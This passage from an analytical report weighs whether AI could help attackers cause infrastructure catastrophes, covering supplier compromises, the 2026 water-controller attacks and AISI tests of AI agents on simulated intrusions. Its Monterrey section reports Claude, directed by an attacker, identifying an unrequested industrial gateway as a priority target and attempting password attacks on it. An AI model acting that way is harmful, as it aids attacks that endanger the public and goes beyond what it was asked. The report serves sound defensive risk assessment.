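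Thirty years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 percent every year, thirty years without one would still occur about one time in five. The record makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with either a small risk or none. It also comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. How far it applies once AI is highly capable depends on why no catastrophe occurred, and there are at least three possible explanations.

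One explanation is difficulty. Lewis thought that most states and all non-state groups lacked the skill to cause physical damage of any kind. This fits the record well for criminals and activists, but less well for the strongest states. Martin reports that the US government believes China could already launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure.

Deterrence better explains China's restraint. According to the same US assessment, such attacks are unlikely outside a serious escalation between the two countries, and Lewis argues that a catastrophic attack would bring equally catastrophic retaliation. Potential attackers cannot be sure of staying anonymous, so they hold back from the largest attacks but continue to spy.

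The remaining explanation is that attackers have little interest in causing a catastrophe, since most states want secrets and political pressure, and most criminals want money. The evidence for this is mixed. Ginter and colleagues argue that states use the cheapest tools that work and keep better ones in reserve, so their past attacks understate their ability. But CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes coordinated attacks on 30 Polish renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant, along with an incident at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Ginter and colleagues attribute the coordinated attacks to Russia and call them a near miss because the power stayed on. Attacking a heat and power plant in December shows little restraint, even if the attack stops short of what would start a war.

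These explanations apply to different attackers. Difficulty holds back everyone, but it is also the barrier that AI is most likely to lower. Deterrence works on a government that directs an AI, because other governments can punish that government. It works on criminals to the extent that they fear arrest or the state that shelters them, and hardly at all on a group with no territory and no wish to survive. An AI acting on its own has no cities or citizens to threaten, and although its operators could shut it down, that prospect might not deter it. Similarly, fear of retaliation may stop leaders from launching the autonomous weapons that Dubber and Lazar describe, but it cannot stop a weapon that has already been launched.

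A criminal who wants a ransom has no interest in causing mass harm, but an extremist might. Whether an AI would depends on the goals and task people have given it and on what it picked up in training, which we can't infer from the history of state conflict. Good defence works against all of them. *Deterring Strategic Cyberattack* calls it the most effective protection for infrastructure, because it makes an attack futile whatever the attacker fears or wants. The historical argument is therefore fairly reassuring about states in peacetime, but for extremists and AI systems acting alone, the reassurance comes almost entirely from how difficult a catastrophic attack is to carry out.

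### Where the three views part

The views disagree on each of the five conditions, though some positions are not fully stated. Supporters of the amplification view, for example, say little about how failures spread, so their entry on that condition gives what their position implies.

| Question | Catastrophic-risk view | Amplification view | Engineering-knowledge view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI find hidden dependencies? | Yes, by combining records that no single operator sees | It finds important equipment faster, mostly by known methods | Records rarely hold all that an attacker must know about a site |
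| Can attackers get in through suppliers? | Yes, and one break-in may open many sites | Yes, through familiar weaknesses that basic security can close | Often, but getting in is the easier part |
| Does access lead to physical damage? | AI supplies the missing expertise | Sometimes, usually as a limited disruption | Seldom, because of plant-specific knowledge and built-in protection |
| Does the failure spread? | Shared suppliers and AI tools could carry it across a region | More local incidents, some at the same time | Spare capacity and manual control contain most failures |
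| Can defenders act in time? | Probably not, because repairs take months or years | Yes, if they do the basics and watch their networks | Yes, if they limit the worst outcomes in advance |

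## Can AI work out hidden dependencies from maintenance and supplier records?

An AI can already pick out an important machine in a network that nobody has described to it, as the intrusion at the Mexican water utility showed in early 2026. The scenario requires the harder task of comparing several firms' records to find a fragile dependency that none of them knew about. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI can do this. Success would depend partly on the AI's skill and partly on whether the records contain the answer.

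### What maintenance records show and leave out

A work order is a short note about one repair, and on its own it reveals little. Several years of work orders, together with asset lists and supplier contracts, can answer most of the questions that matter for judging how fragile a service is, although each answer may be wrong:

| Question | What the records can show | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
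| Do several sites share it? | Two towns that count on the same spare part or repair firm | A neighbour's informal promise to lend a pump |
| Is it ageing? | Installation date, frequent repairs | A rebuild that nobody entered |
| Is it hard to replace? | Long delivery times, a discontinued model | A spare that a technician keeps on an unlisted shelf |
| Is it under repair? | An open work order | A finished job that nobody closed in the system |
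| Who may connect to it? | Service contracts, access lists | A temporary connection that became permanent |

These gaps can make a town look more fragile than it is, for example when the records omit a spare or a workaround that only the night shift knows. They can also make it look safer than it is, for example when an old drawing still shows a backup pipe that was removed long ago.

Many work orders also leave out information an outsider might expect. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, examined a month of real records from a rice-processing plant before building a system to interpret such records. The entries listed parts and costs but mostly omitted the symptom, the cause and the repair. One elevator had three orders within a month, but nothing linked them as a recurring problem. Staff had labelled some bearing and belt replacements "preventive" and similar jobs "corrective". Senior technicians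 know much of the missing information, but they take that knowledge with them when they leave.

*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for interviews, site walks and direct observation as well as documents. In its example, an operator mentions that a pump needs a manual restart whenever its controller fails. A thief who had only the equipment list would see the pump and the controller, but probably not the need for a manual restart.

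### What state-linked intruders have taken

Engineering records are valuable enough for state-linked groups to steal, even though they are incomplete. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. CISA's February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*, describes the group's break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In one, the group collected diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear, and probably stole them. In another, it looked through folders of construction drawings. The agencies concluded that the group mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. They also saw signs that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

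Volt Typhoon may not usually steal documents. CISA agrees with industry reports that the group typically takes login details, studies the network and leaves other data where it is. Some of its victims were small organisations with limited security that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places. The group may have chosen them because others depend on them, or because they were easy to enter.

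More recent cases involve data closer to the machinery. Dragos watched Voltzite, another name for Volt Typhoon, extract configuration files and alarm data and investigate what would make a process shut down. Dragos' *Launched* describes a group, Azurite, taking similar files, along with operational information that Dragos considers useful only for disruption. Help Net Security reports that in 2026 a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran extracted project files from industrial controllers.

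Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone used AI to read the stolen files or compared one victim's files with another's. A state can also employ engineers to read them. Still, a group that has broken into many operators could hold records from all of them, which is more than any single operator has. An attacker may therefore already have the records to search for dependencies across firms.

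### The Monterrey water utility

The clearest public example of an AI singling out industrial equipment during a real attack comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to help break into Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, the firm that uncovered the campaign, counted nine agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives eleven organisations plus the water utility. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the attacker hacked into several of the victims manually.

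Gambit asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility, which serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos studied more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and repair tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and report on it in Spanish. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long. Dragos estimated that the AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

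The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. One server ran an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control systems and the office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker had not asked about industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude nevertheless identified the gateway, classed it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. According to WaterISAC, this happened within hours of the attacker first entering the office network.

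Claude then recommended guessing the gateway's password and ran two rounds of automated attempts. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see how the plant was running. Help Net Security reports that Claude attacked the gateway because the human attacker told it to.

This is a real case of uplift, because the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and the AI supplied it. Dragos points out that far more attackers know office networks than industrial ones. If AI steers even a small share of them towards control systems, operators will face many more attempts.

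The case is much weaker evidence that AI can find hidden dependencies. The gateway was one machine in one organisation, its maker had published documentation for it, and a control engineer would have known at once what it was for. The spare motor that two of the pump contractor's towns unknowingly share is different, because neither town's network holds a record of the overlap. To find the overlap, an AI would need records covering both towns. It would have to work out that two entries refer to the same motor, then notice that each town's emergency plan assumes the other town's pump is working.

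The attacker did use AI to read in bulk elsewhere in the campaign. The security company SOCRadar describes a GPT model that turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 structured reports. All of those servers belonged to Mexico's tax authority, so the model handled a large volume of data but did not have to compare organisations. One correct identification also doesn't establish an error rate. To calculate one, investigators would have to count how many unimportant machines the models had also marked as valuable.

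### How well language models extract equipment and dependencies

Studies with defensive or industrial aims provide error rates, though for easier tasks than the one in the scenario. The closest is by Nurjahan and colleagues, who gave three language models nine documents about gas, water and electricity systems, one document for each system. They compared the results with a list they had compiled by hand:

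| What the models had to find | In the human list | Proposed by the models | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entity, such as a pump or a controller | 284 | 2,692 | 197 |
| Both ends of a dependency, in the right direction | 102 | 215 | 4 |
| A complete dependency, including the kind of relationship | 102 | 218 | 1 |

The models found 69 percent of the entities on the human list, but only 7 percent of the entities they proposed were on it. They did far worse on dependencies, mainly because they linked the wrong entities. In 150 of the 215 proposed pairs, neither entity was on the list. Two other pairs had the right equipment but reversed the dependency, which would make a supplier look like the customer. The models also rarely agreed, and only six of the 221 dependencies left at the end of the process came from more than one model.

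These scores probably understate what AI can do. The human list was deliberately conservative, so a proposal that matched nothing on it could still be true. Of the unmatched entities, 91 differed from a listed name only in details such as spacing or a plural. The models were also small (4 to 12 billion parameters) and much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

The models did better on the three synthetic documents than on the other six. About 25 percent of the entities they proposed from the synthetic documents matched the list, compared with 5 percent for the others. The only dependency they recovered in full also came from a synthetic document, and they fully recovered none of the 58 listed dependencies in the other six.

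Maintenance logs are hard to read for a different reason, because technicians write them in abbreviations for colleagues who already know the machine. Raj tested an open OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting, on 399 invented work orders modelled on those of the rice plant, and compared it with a set of handwritten rules. The model named the right component 87 percent of the time and the right type of failure 55 percent of the time, compared with 96 and 89 percent for the rules. The model often took the label "preventive" literally and classified breakdowns as planned work. When Raj let it overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the results, which made the plant look healthier than it was. However, the comparison favours the rules, because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the test data.

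*A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on sorting more than 400 real wind-turbine logs by type of maintenance and type of fault. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the whole set for $2.31. A specialist can need two working weeks to process one wind farm's full records by hand, so the claim that AI makes reading maintenance logs cheap is well founded.

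It is less clear whether GPT-5 labelled the logs correctly. Malyi and colleagues scored the other models by how closely their answers matched GPT-5's, which matched the most common answer only about 80 percent of the time. The models' answers matched more often on which component was involved than on what the technicians had done to it. Human experts are not a reliable standard either. In an earlier study that Malyi and colleagues cite, two expert organisations labelled the same data, and their failure rates differed by more than 300 percent for some parts of the turbine.

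None of these three studies tests whether a model can find a dependency between operators. Nurjahan and colleagues excluded this by design, since their software could not link equipment in one project to equipment in another. No published test of this ability has been found.

Stronger models should avoid some of these errors. A stronger model would not take "preventive" literally in a note about a broken bearing, and it would more often recognise two names for the same pump. If nobody recorded a cause, it could at best guess one. Wrong entries are harder still. In two of the five questions that Raj's full system got wrong, the records mostly gave old age as the cause when the true cause was poor lubrication or moisture. Even a perfect model would have had good reason to make the same mistake from those records.

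### From reading everything to finding something new

A system that compares thousands of records will find many coincidences that look like weaknesses, and the rarer real weaknesses are, the more the false ones will outnumber them.

Suppose five of the 1,770 pairs among the contractor's sixty utilities share a serious hidden weakness, and an AI detects 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These figures are invented, and generous compared with the results above. The AI would flag about 93 pairs, of which four or five would be real. Checking all 34,220 groups of three at the same error rate could add about 1,700 false alarms.

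Such a list would still help an attacker, because a pair picked from it would be about 17 times as likely to be real as a pair picked at random. But an attacker would find it harder to check than the contractor, who can send someone to the warehouse to count the motors. The attacker has to find a second record, which may repeat the mistake in the first, or probe the equipment and risk discovery. A second AI model is not much of a check if it reads the same file. Nurjahan and colleagues treat agreement between such models as several interpretations of one piece of evidence.

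An attacker who wants to cause any disruption at all, and who needs few resources for each attempt, could skip the checking and act on the whole list, accepting that most attempts will achieve nothing. An attacker who wants a long outage across a region at a chosen moment can't do this, because the early failures would alert the operators. False positives therefore protect better against the planned catastrophe in the scenario than against scattered local disruptions.

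Researchers also have no complete list of real dependencies to check an AI's findings against. If operators have not noticed a dependency, it will be missing from the list used for scoring, and a true discovery will count as an error. The 2,495 unmatched entities in the study by Nurjahan and colleagues may include both true discoveries and errors, and the team has yet to sort them. Real outages and emergency exercises reveal some hidden dependencies, but too few to measure an AI's accuracy with any confidence.

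### A blind test on an invented region

Researchers who lack a list of real dependencies to check an AI's answers against could test it on an invented region. One team would simulate several dozen power, water and transport operators, along with their suppliers and repair firms, and decide in advance which dependencies were brittle. Another team would write the records, including flaws found in real ones, such as outdated drawings, faults with no recorded cause and spare parts missing from inventories. The AI would see only these records. Nobody would have to touch a working system, and the results would reveal no real weak points.

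Raj's study is a small precedent. It planted four patterns in the invented rice-plant records and kept the answers in a separate file. The system ranked the planted problem machine first for downtime and flagged all seven failures of a type missing from its vocabulary. The pattern closest to a hidden dependency was a drive belt shared by several elevators, but Raj gives no score for it.

A test of the full scenario would need some further features:

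- Some brittle dependencies would be visible in one firm's records, and others only to someone who compared several firms.
- Decoys would look fragile on paper but have a spare or a workaround that the records omit.
- A few regions would contain no brittle dependency, to see whether the AI reported one anyway.
- Human analysts, analysts with AI and an ordinary database search would work from the same records under the same time limit.

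Each entrant would submit a short ranked list of components, with a probability for each. The organisers would remove each listed component in the simulation and measure how many people lost service and for how long. They would also run the AI twice, once with each firm's records separate and once with all the records together, to see how much combining them helped.

If the AI found most of the planted links between firms with few false alarms, and the analysts and the database search missed them, the catastrophic-risk view would have the evidence it now lacks on this condition. If the database search did just as well, the main danger would come from anyone who gathered the records in one place, with or without AI. If the AI's list were mostly decoys, attackers would still need skilled people to check each lead, and the shortage of such people would still protect infrastructure.

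Even a good score might not carry over to real records, which have flaws that a test designer would not think to imitate. With the operators' consent, a follow-up test could give the AI records from before a real outage or emergency exercise and ask it to name the weak points that the event later exposed. The organisers would have to choose an event that was not covered in the model's training data.

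## Do suppliers and remote maintenance give attackers a way in?

Suppliers do give attackers a way in, and the largest known cases happened before AI could have helped much. In three separate attacks, in 2017, 2020 and 2022, attackers broke into a supplier and reached thousands of its customers through channels the customers trusted. None of these attacks damaged industrial machinery. The attackers who stopped water pumps in American towns in the summer of 2026 seem mostly to have used controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Since some kind of access is easy to get without a supplier, the scenario depends on what going through a supplier adds.

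### SolarWinds, NotPetya and Viasat

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers broke into the company in 2019 and hid a back door in its updates. About 18,000 customers installed a corrupted update in 2020 because it came from SolarWinds and carried the company's genuine digital signature. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

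The attackers went further into only a small share of these networks: in February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1 percent of the 18,000 that had installed the update. The aim was spying, so most of the 18,000 were probably of little interest, and following up each one would have taken skilled work and raised the risk of discovery. About a quarter of the roughly 1,500 electric utilities that share data with NERC, the North American grid regulator, had installed the software, and no blackout followed. An intruder who wanted blackouts would have started with a foothold in several hundred utilities, but would still have had to get from the network-monitoring software to the systems that control generators. If AI agents could follow up thousands of footholds at once, the shortage of skilled labour would matter less.

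NotPetya, the malware that stopped Maersk for a week in 2017, first spread through an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. The attackers took over the program's update channel and sent out code that made computers unusable and spread by itself through each company's network, so a multinational with one small office in Ukraine could lose computers on several continents. The drug company Merck had to interrupt vaccine production. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, alleged in a lawsuit that the malware arrived over a permanent connection to the supplier of its dictation software. If so, the hospitals were harmed because their supplier had been careless about an accounting program that the hospitals had probably never heard of.

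The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for the attack. But the attackers could not control where the malware spread, and it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. It destroyed office computers but not industrial controllers, so production stopped only where a firm could not work without its office systems. An attacker could use such malware to cause expensive damage in many places without understanding any dependencies, but could not rely on it to cut off one region's water on a chosen day.

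The attack on the satellite company Viasat is the closest example of attackers getting in through remote maintenance. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service through a poorly configured remote-access system. They sent ordinary management commands that wiped the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. Another company, Skylogic, ran that part of the network for Viasat, so the customers were relying on their supplier's contractor.

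The modems also linked about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, to their manufacturer, Enercon. Ukrainian communications were the likely target, so the attackers may have hit this hidden dependency without knowing about it. The turbines lost remote monitoring, and replacing the modems took weeks. But the dependency was not brittle, because the turbines kept generating electricity automatically without the satellite link. If a fault had called for a remote restart, a technician would have had to drive out to the turbine.

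An older operation got closer to industrial equipment. According to a US indictment made public in 2022, Russian intelligence officers hid malware in software updates from makers of industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014, infecting more than 17,000 devices. They too were spying. Attackers can evidently reach industrial equipment through a supplier, but none of these four operations used that access to break it.

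### The 2026 attacks on industrial controllers

The 2026 attacks on US infrastructure caused physical effects, mostly without a break-in at a supplier. Seven US agencies describe one campaign in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in April and updated in July. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers at water, energy and local government sites. The group connected to internet-exposed controllers, copied their program files and altered some of them. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without staff knowing. The agencies report that the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses in a few cases. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies tie to Iran's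 Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices.

A larger wave of hacks hit water utilities in late July. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Residents drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control of the pump, and the flow was back in a couple of hours. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a brief state of emergency, and Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight.

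Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents in the first few days, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers locked operators out of their controllers, and some places lost water pressure or flooded. The harm to each utility depended partly on what its controller did, since some only monitored equipment, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. By early August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in a dozen states, without widespread disruption to supply or treatment.

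The first federal figure for the size of the wave came at the end of August, when CISA said it had seen malicious activity in July against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). According to McLaughlin, the country has more than 150,000 such systems, so fewer than one in a thousand were counted. Even so, Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets having their operations affected at once. On this report's severity scale, these were local disruptions that happened to coincide.

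Britain may have had a related case at about the same time. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply. The type of plant and the devices involved are not public. In late November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) described a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in both countries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the group has moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The group still relies on internet-facing controllers.

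### What the August advisory establishes

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking industrial controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), describes AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring software and aimed at equipment in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies judge that the attackers were probably studying these sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

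This is official evidence that attackers already use AI against industrial controllers, which the intruder at the Monterrey water utility never reached. It fits the amplification view well, because the attackers were looking for known flaws and weak passwords. But the agencies do not say how they recognised the scripts as AI-written or give any measurements to support the word "dramatically".

The advisory does not show an AI choosing a fragile dependency. The attackers found their targets with internet scanning services, which list exposed equipment regardless of its importance. The advisory also does not describe a cascade; the agencies mention cascading effects only in a list of possible consequences of unauthorised access.

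It is also unclear whether AI played a part in the July water attacks. Sabin says the device in the August advisory played a key role in those attacks, but at the end of July the FBI had seen the attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers. CPO Magazine's *CISA* reports that attackers frequently use AI to write scripts for gaining access, but this is a general observation, and the July attackers could have done what they did without AI.

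### Equipment that owners do not know is exposed

The advisory's most important warning about suppliers is to owners who rely on integrators, the outside firms that install and connect control equipment. These firms may have remote access to the controllers, and the agencies say owners "may not realize that their systems are exposed and at risk". In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, Greig (2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of an industrial security-testing company, who takes the advisory to mean that most users do not know their systems are exposed. The agencies do not say how many owners are unaware, and Proctor's company sells the tests that would find the exposure.

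An alert from CISA (2026) on 30 July explains how an owner can miss the exposure. The July activity involved mobile-network modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed, and these may not appear in a utility's records or routine security scans. CISA therefore told even utilities with mature security to check their outside connections. The pump contractor in the earlier example might fit a modem at a remote pumping station so that its technicians can check the pump without a two-hour drive. An attacker could then reach the pump through the modem without breaking into the contractor, even if the utility had passed its own security review.

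A contractor probably works the same way for all its customers. The FBI found similarities in the networks that third parties had set up for several victims, and warned that these could let attackers "multiply successes" across customers. At one organisation, staff found altered controller files at several sites. These findings are the best official evidence from 2026 that suppliers affect how far an attack reaches, but the FBI describes the similarities as an opportunity for attackers and does not say that attackers deliberately exploited them.

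A shared integrator or a common type of installation could also explain why the attacks were concentrated in Minnesota. A CSIS count reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota. Better reporting is another possible explanation, since Minnesota's state technology staff were in touch with the affected towns early on. Minnesota officials had not publicly identified the access method when The Hacker News (2026) covered the attacks, so the supplier explanation is only a guess.

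Suppliers also affect how quickly a utility recovers. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) advises utilities to keep their own backup of the code that runs their controllers, so that the integrator does not hold the only copy. Without its own backup, a utility whose controllers have been tampered with has to wait for the integrator to restore the code, and so does every other customer in the same position.

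### Who was behind the attacks

The US government has not officially said who carried out the July attacks. The seven agencies attribute the earlier campaign to a group affiliated with Iran, but neither the FBI's July notice nor the August advisory names an attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies blame the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that the pattern of targets points to Iran.

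Reports conflict on whether anyone has claimed responsibility. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers did, whereas McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that no well-known Iranian group had taken credit. A claim would be weak evidence because, as CSIS notes, Iranian groups use publicity to magnify attacks and may exaggerate their effects. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) treats the group in Unit 42's report as the one behind earlier attacks on American water utilities, but that report is a company's finding, not a government attribution.

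Getting in seems to have taken little skill, whoever was responsible for the July attack. Uncertainty about who did it therefore matters more for predicting the next attack than for judging how easy access is.

### How common supplier access is

Surveys suggest that outside access to industrial systems is common, but their estimates of how often it leads to a breach differ. In a 2024 Ponemon Institute survey of 1,056 security professionals for the remote-access company Cyolo, 73 percent said their organisations gave third parties access to their operational technology (OT). Those organisations let in an average of 77 outside firms each, too many for most security teams to know how each one normally works.

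Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives the broadest figure on actual breaches. It finds that a third party was involved in 30 percent of 12,195 confirmed breaches, up from 15 percent the year before. But most of these breaches concern office data, and Verizon also counts flaws in software that a victim had bought as third-party involvement, so the share in which someone misused a contractor's connection must be smaller.

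Two 2025 surveys on the security of industrial and other physical systems gave results that are hard to reconcile. The security company Claroty asked 1,100 professionals, and 46 percent said their organisation had suffered a breach through third-party access in the previous 12 months. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked more than 300 industrial security professionals, and only 22 percent reported any incident in the previous year. About half of those incidents began with unauthorised external access, which includes access through suppliers' connections but also other routes. A breach through a supplier is itself an incident, so the two surveys must have reached different kinds of organisation or counted different things. Claroty's respondents may have counted minor events, and the company sells products that secure remote access.

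The only 2026 figure measures the quality of protection. BriefGlance's *Federal Alert Confirms Security Firm's Dire Warning on Infrastructure* reports that vendor remote access was the weakest capability assessed in the security firm Tosi's study of 77 large American companies. Manufacturers scored 1.67 out of 5 for securing vendors' access to factory equipment. Tosi also has a commercial interest, and a sample of large companies is weak evidence about small water utilities, which make up 81 percent of US public water systems, according to a security executive quoted by CPO Magazine.

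These surveys support the claim that supplier connections are common and often poorly protected, but they do not reliably measure how often attackers use those connections to reach industrial equipment.

### Whether attackers need a supplier

Attackers who can find open controllers with a search tool have little reason to spend months inside a supplier, especially if they only want headlines and a few days of alarm. The events of 2026 support this objection, since the seven agencies, CISA and Unit 42 all describe attackers who connected directly to exposed equipment. Akoto (2026), in *Iranian hackers and America’s Achilles heel on water*, singles out the default passwords that come with equipment, which some owners never change. McLaughlin describes the July targets as low-hanging fruit.

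The objection is weaker against an attacker who wants to reach many sites, because a supplier greatly increases what one successful break-in is worth:

| Incident | Break-ins needed | What came within reach |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | One software firm | Companies in more than 60 countries |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | One software firm | About 18,000 organisations |
| Viasat, 2022 | One management network | Tens of thousands of modems |
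| Exposed controllers, from November 2023 | Roughly one per device | At least 75 devices |
| Exposed water systems, July 2026 | Roughly one per system | More than 100 systems |

The SolarWinds update reached at least a hundred times as many targets as the July attacks, although the two counts use different units and not all of the 18,000 SolarWinds customers within reach were harmed. A supplier's update can also cause widespread disruption without an attacker, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers.

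An attacker who compromises a supplier can also reach customers who have secured their own systems. Suppose that six of the contractor's sixty utilities have left a controller open to the internet. An attacker with a search tool can reach those six, but one who controls the contractor's maintenance connections can reach all sixty, including the 54 that have no exposed controller but have to give the contractor access. The victims of the SolarWinds operation, for example, included FireEye, the security company that discovered it.

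The difference is greater still for the weakness central to this scenario, which two utilities share without knowing it. An attacker might have to disable equipment at both to exploit it. Six exposed utilities form only 15 of the 1,770 possible pairs, so if exposure is random, the chance that both utilities in a given pair are exposed is less than 1 percent. The contractor can reach both utilities in every pair. The chance is probably higher than this, because exposure is unlikely to be entirely random: a contractor that leaves one customer's modem open may well do the same for the next. Even so, an attacker targeting a particular dependency needs a supplier's access far more than an opportunistic attacker does.

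Attacking through a supplier has drawbacks for the attacker. The SolarWinds operation took more than a year from the first break-in to its discovery, and the discovery alerted every customer at once. When attackers target exposed controllers directly, each owner has to find and fix its own. A supplier's access may also reach only office computers or a monitoring screen, depending on what each customer allows. An intruder gains much less from a contractor that can only read a pump's temperature than from one that can change how the pump runs, and the surveys do not separate the two.

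## How well AI systems carry out long intrusions

An intruder who enters a network usually has to explore it, gain further access and move between machines before reaching anything important. The SolarWinds attackers did this in only a small share of the networks open to them. AI models can now do much of this work alone, at least in simulated office networks. In November 2026, one model succeeded in all twelve attempts to break through the hardest such network that the British government's testers had built. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do this while a security team is trying to stop it, and there is far less evidence about industrial networks.

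The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. It uses short tasks to measure individual skills, and cyber ranges to see whether a model can combine those skills over a whole intrusion.

### Short tasks timed against human experts

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the short tasks. In each one, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, and AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to do it. AISI then uses the model's results to calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

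In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

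These estimates are uncertain, partly because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. The trend also rests on a small number of models, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. METR, a research non-profit, uses a similar method for software tasks in general, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

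AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. Although this limit lowers scores, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The tasks therefore show that its time horizon is long, but they can't be used to measure how long it is.

### Two simulated networks

A real intrusion requires dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two cyber ranges AISI used to test how well AI models carry out such attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, then raised the estimate to 20. The other, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on a simulated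 industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to plan the rest of the attack alone.

| Model | Corporate range (32 steps) | Industrial range (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February 2026 | Not finished; best single run reached 22 steps | Averages of 1.2 to 1.4 steps; best run 3 |
| First Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
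| Later Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Progress on the corporate range had been steady before April. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Using more tokens takes no special skill, so an attacker can partly make up for a lack of expertise by paying for more of them.

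Step counts overstate the early results. The run that reached 22 of 32 steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work, because the later steps are harder.

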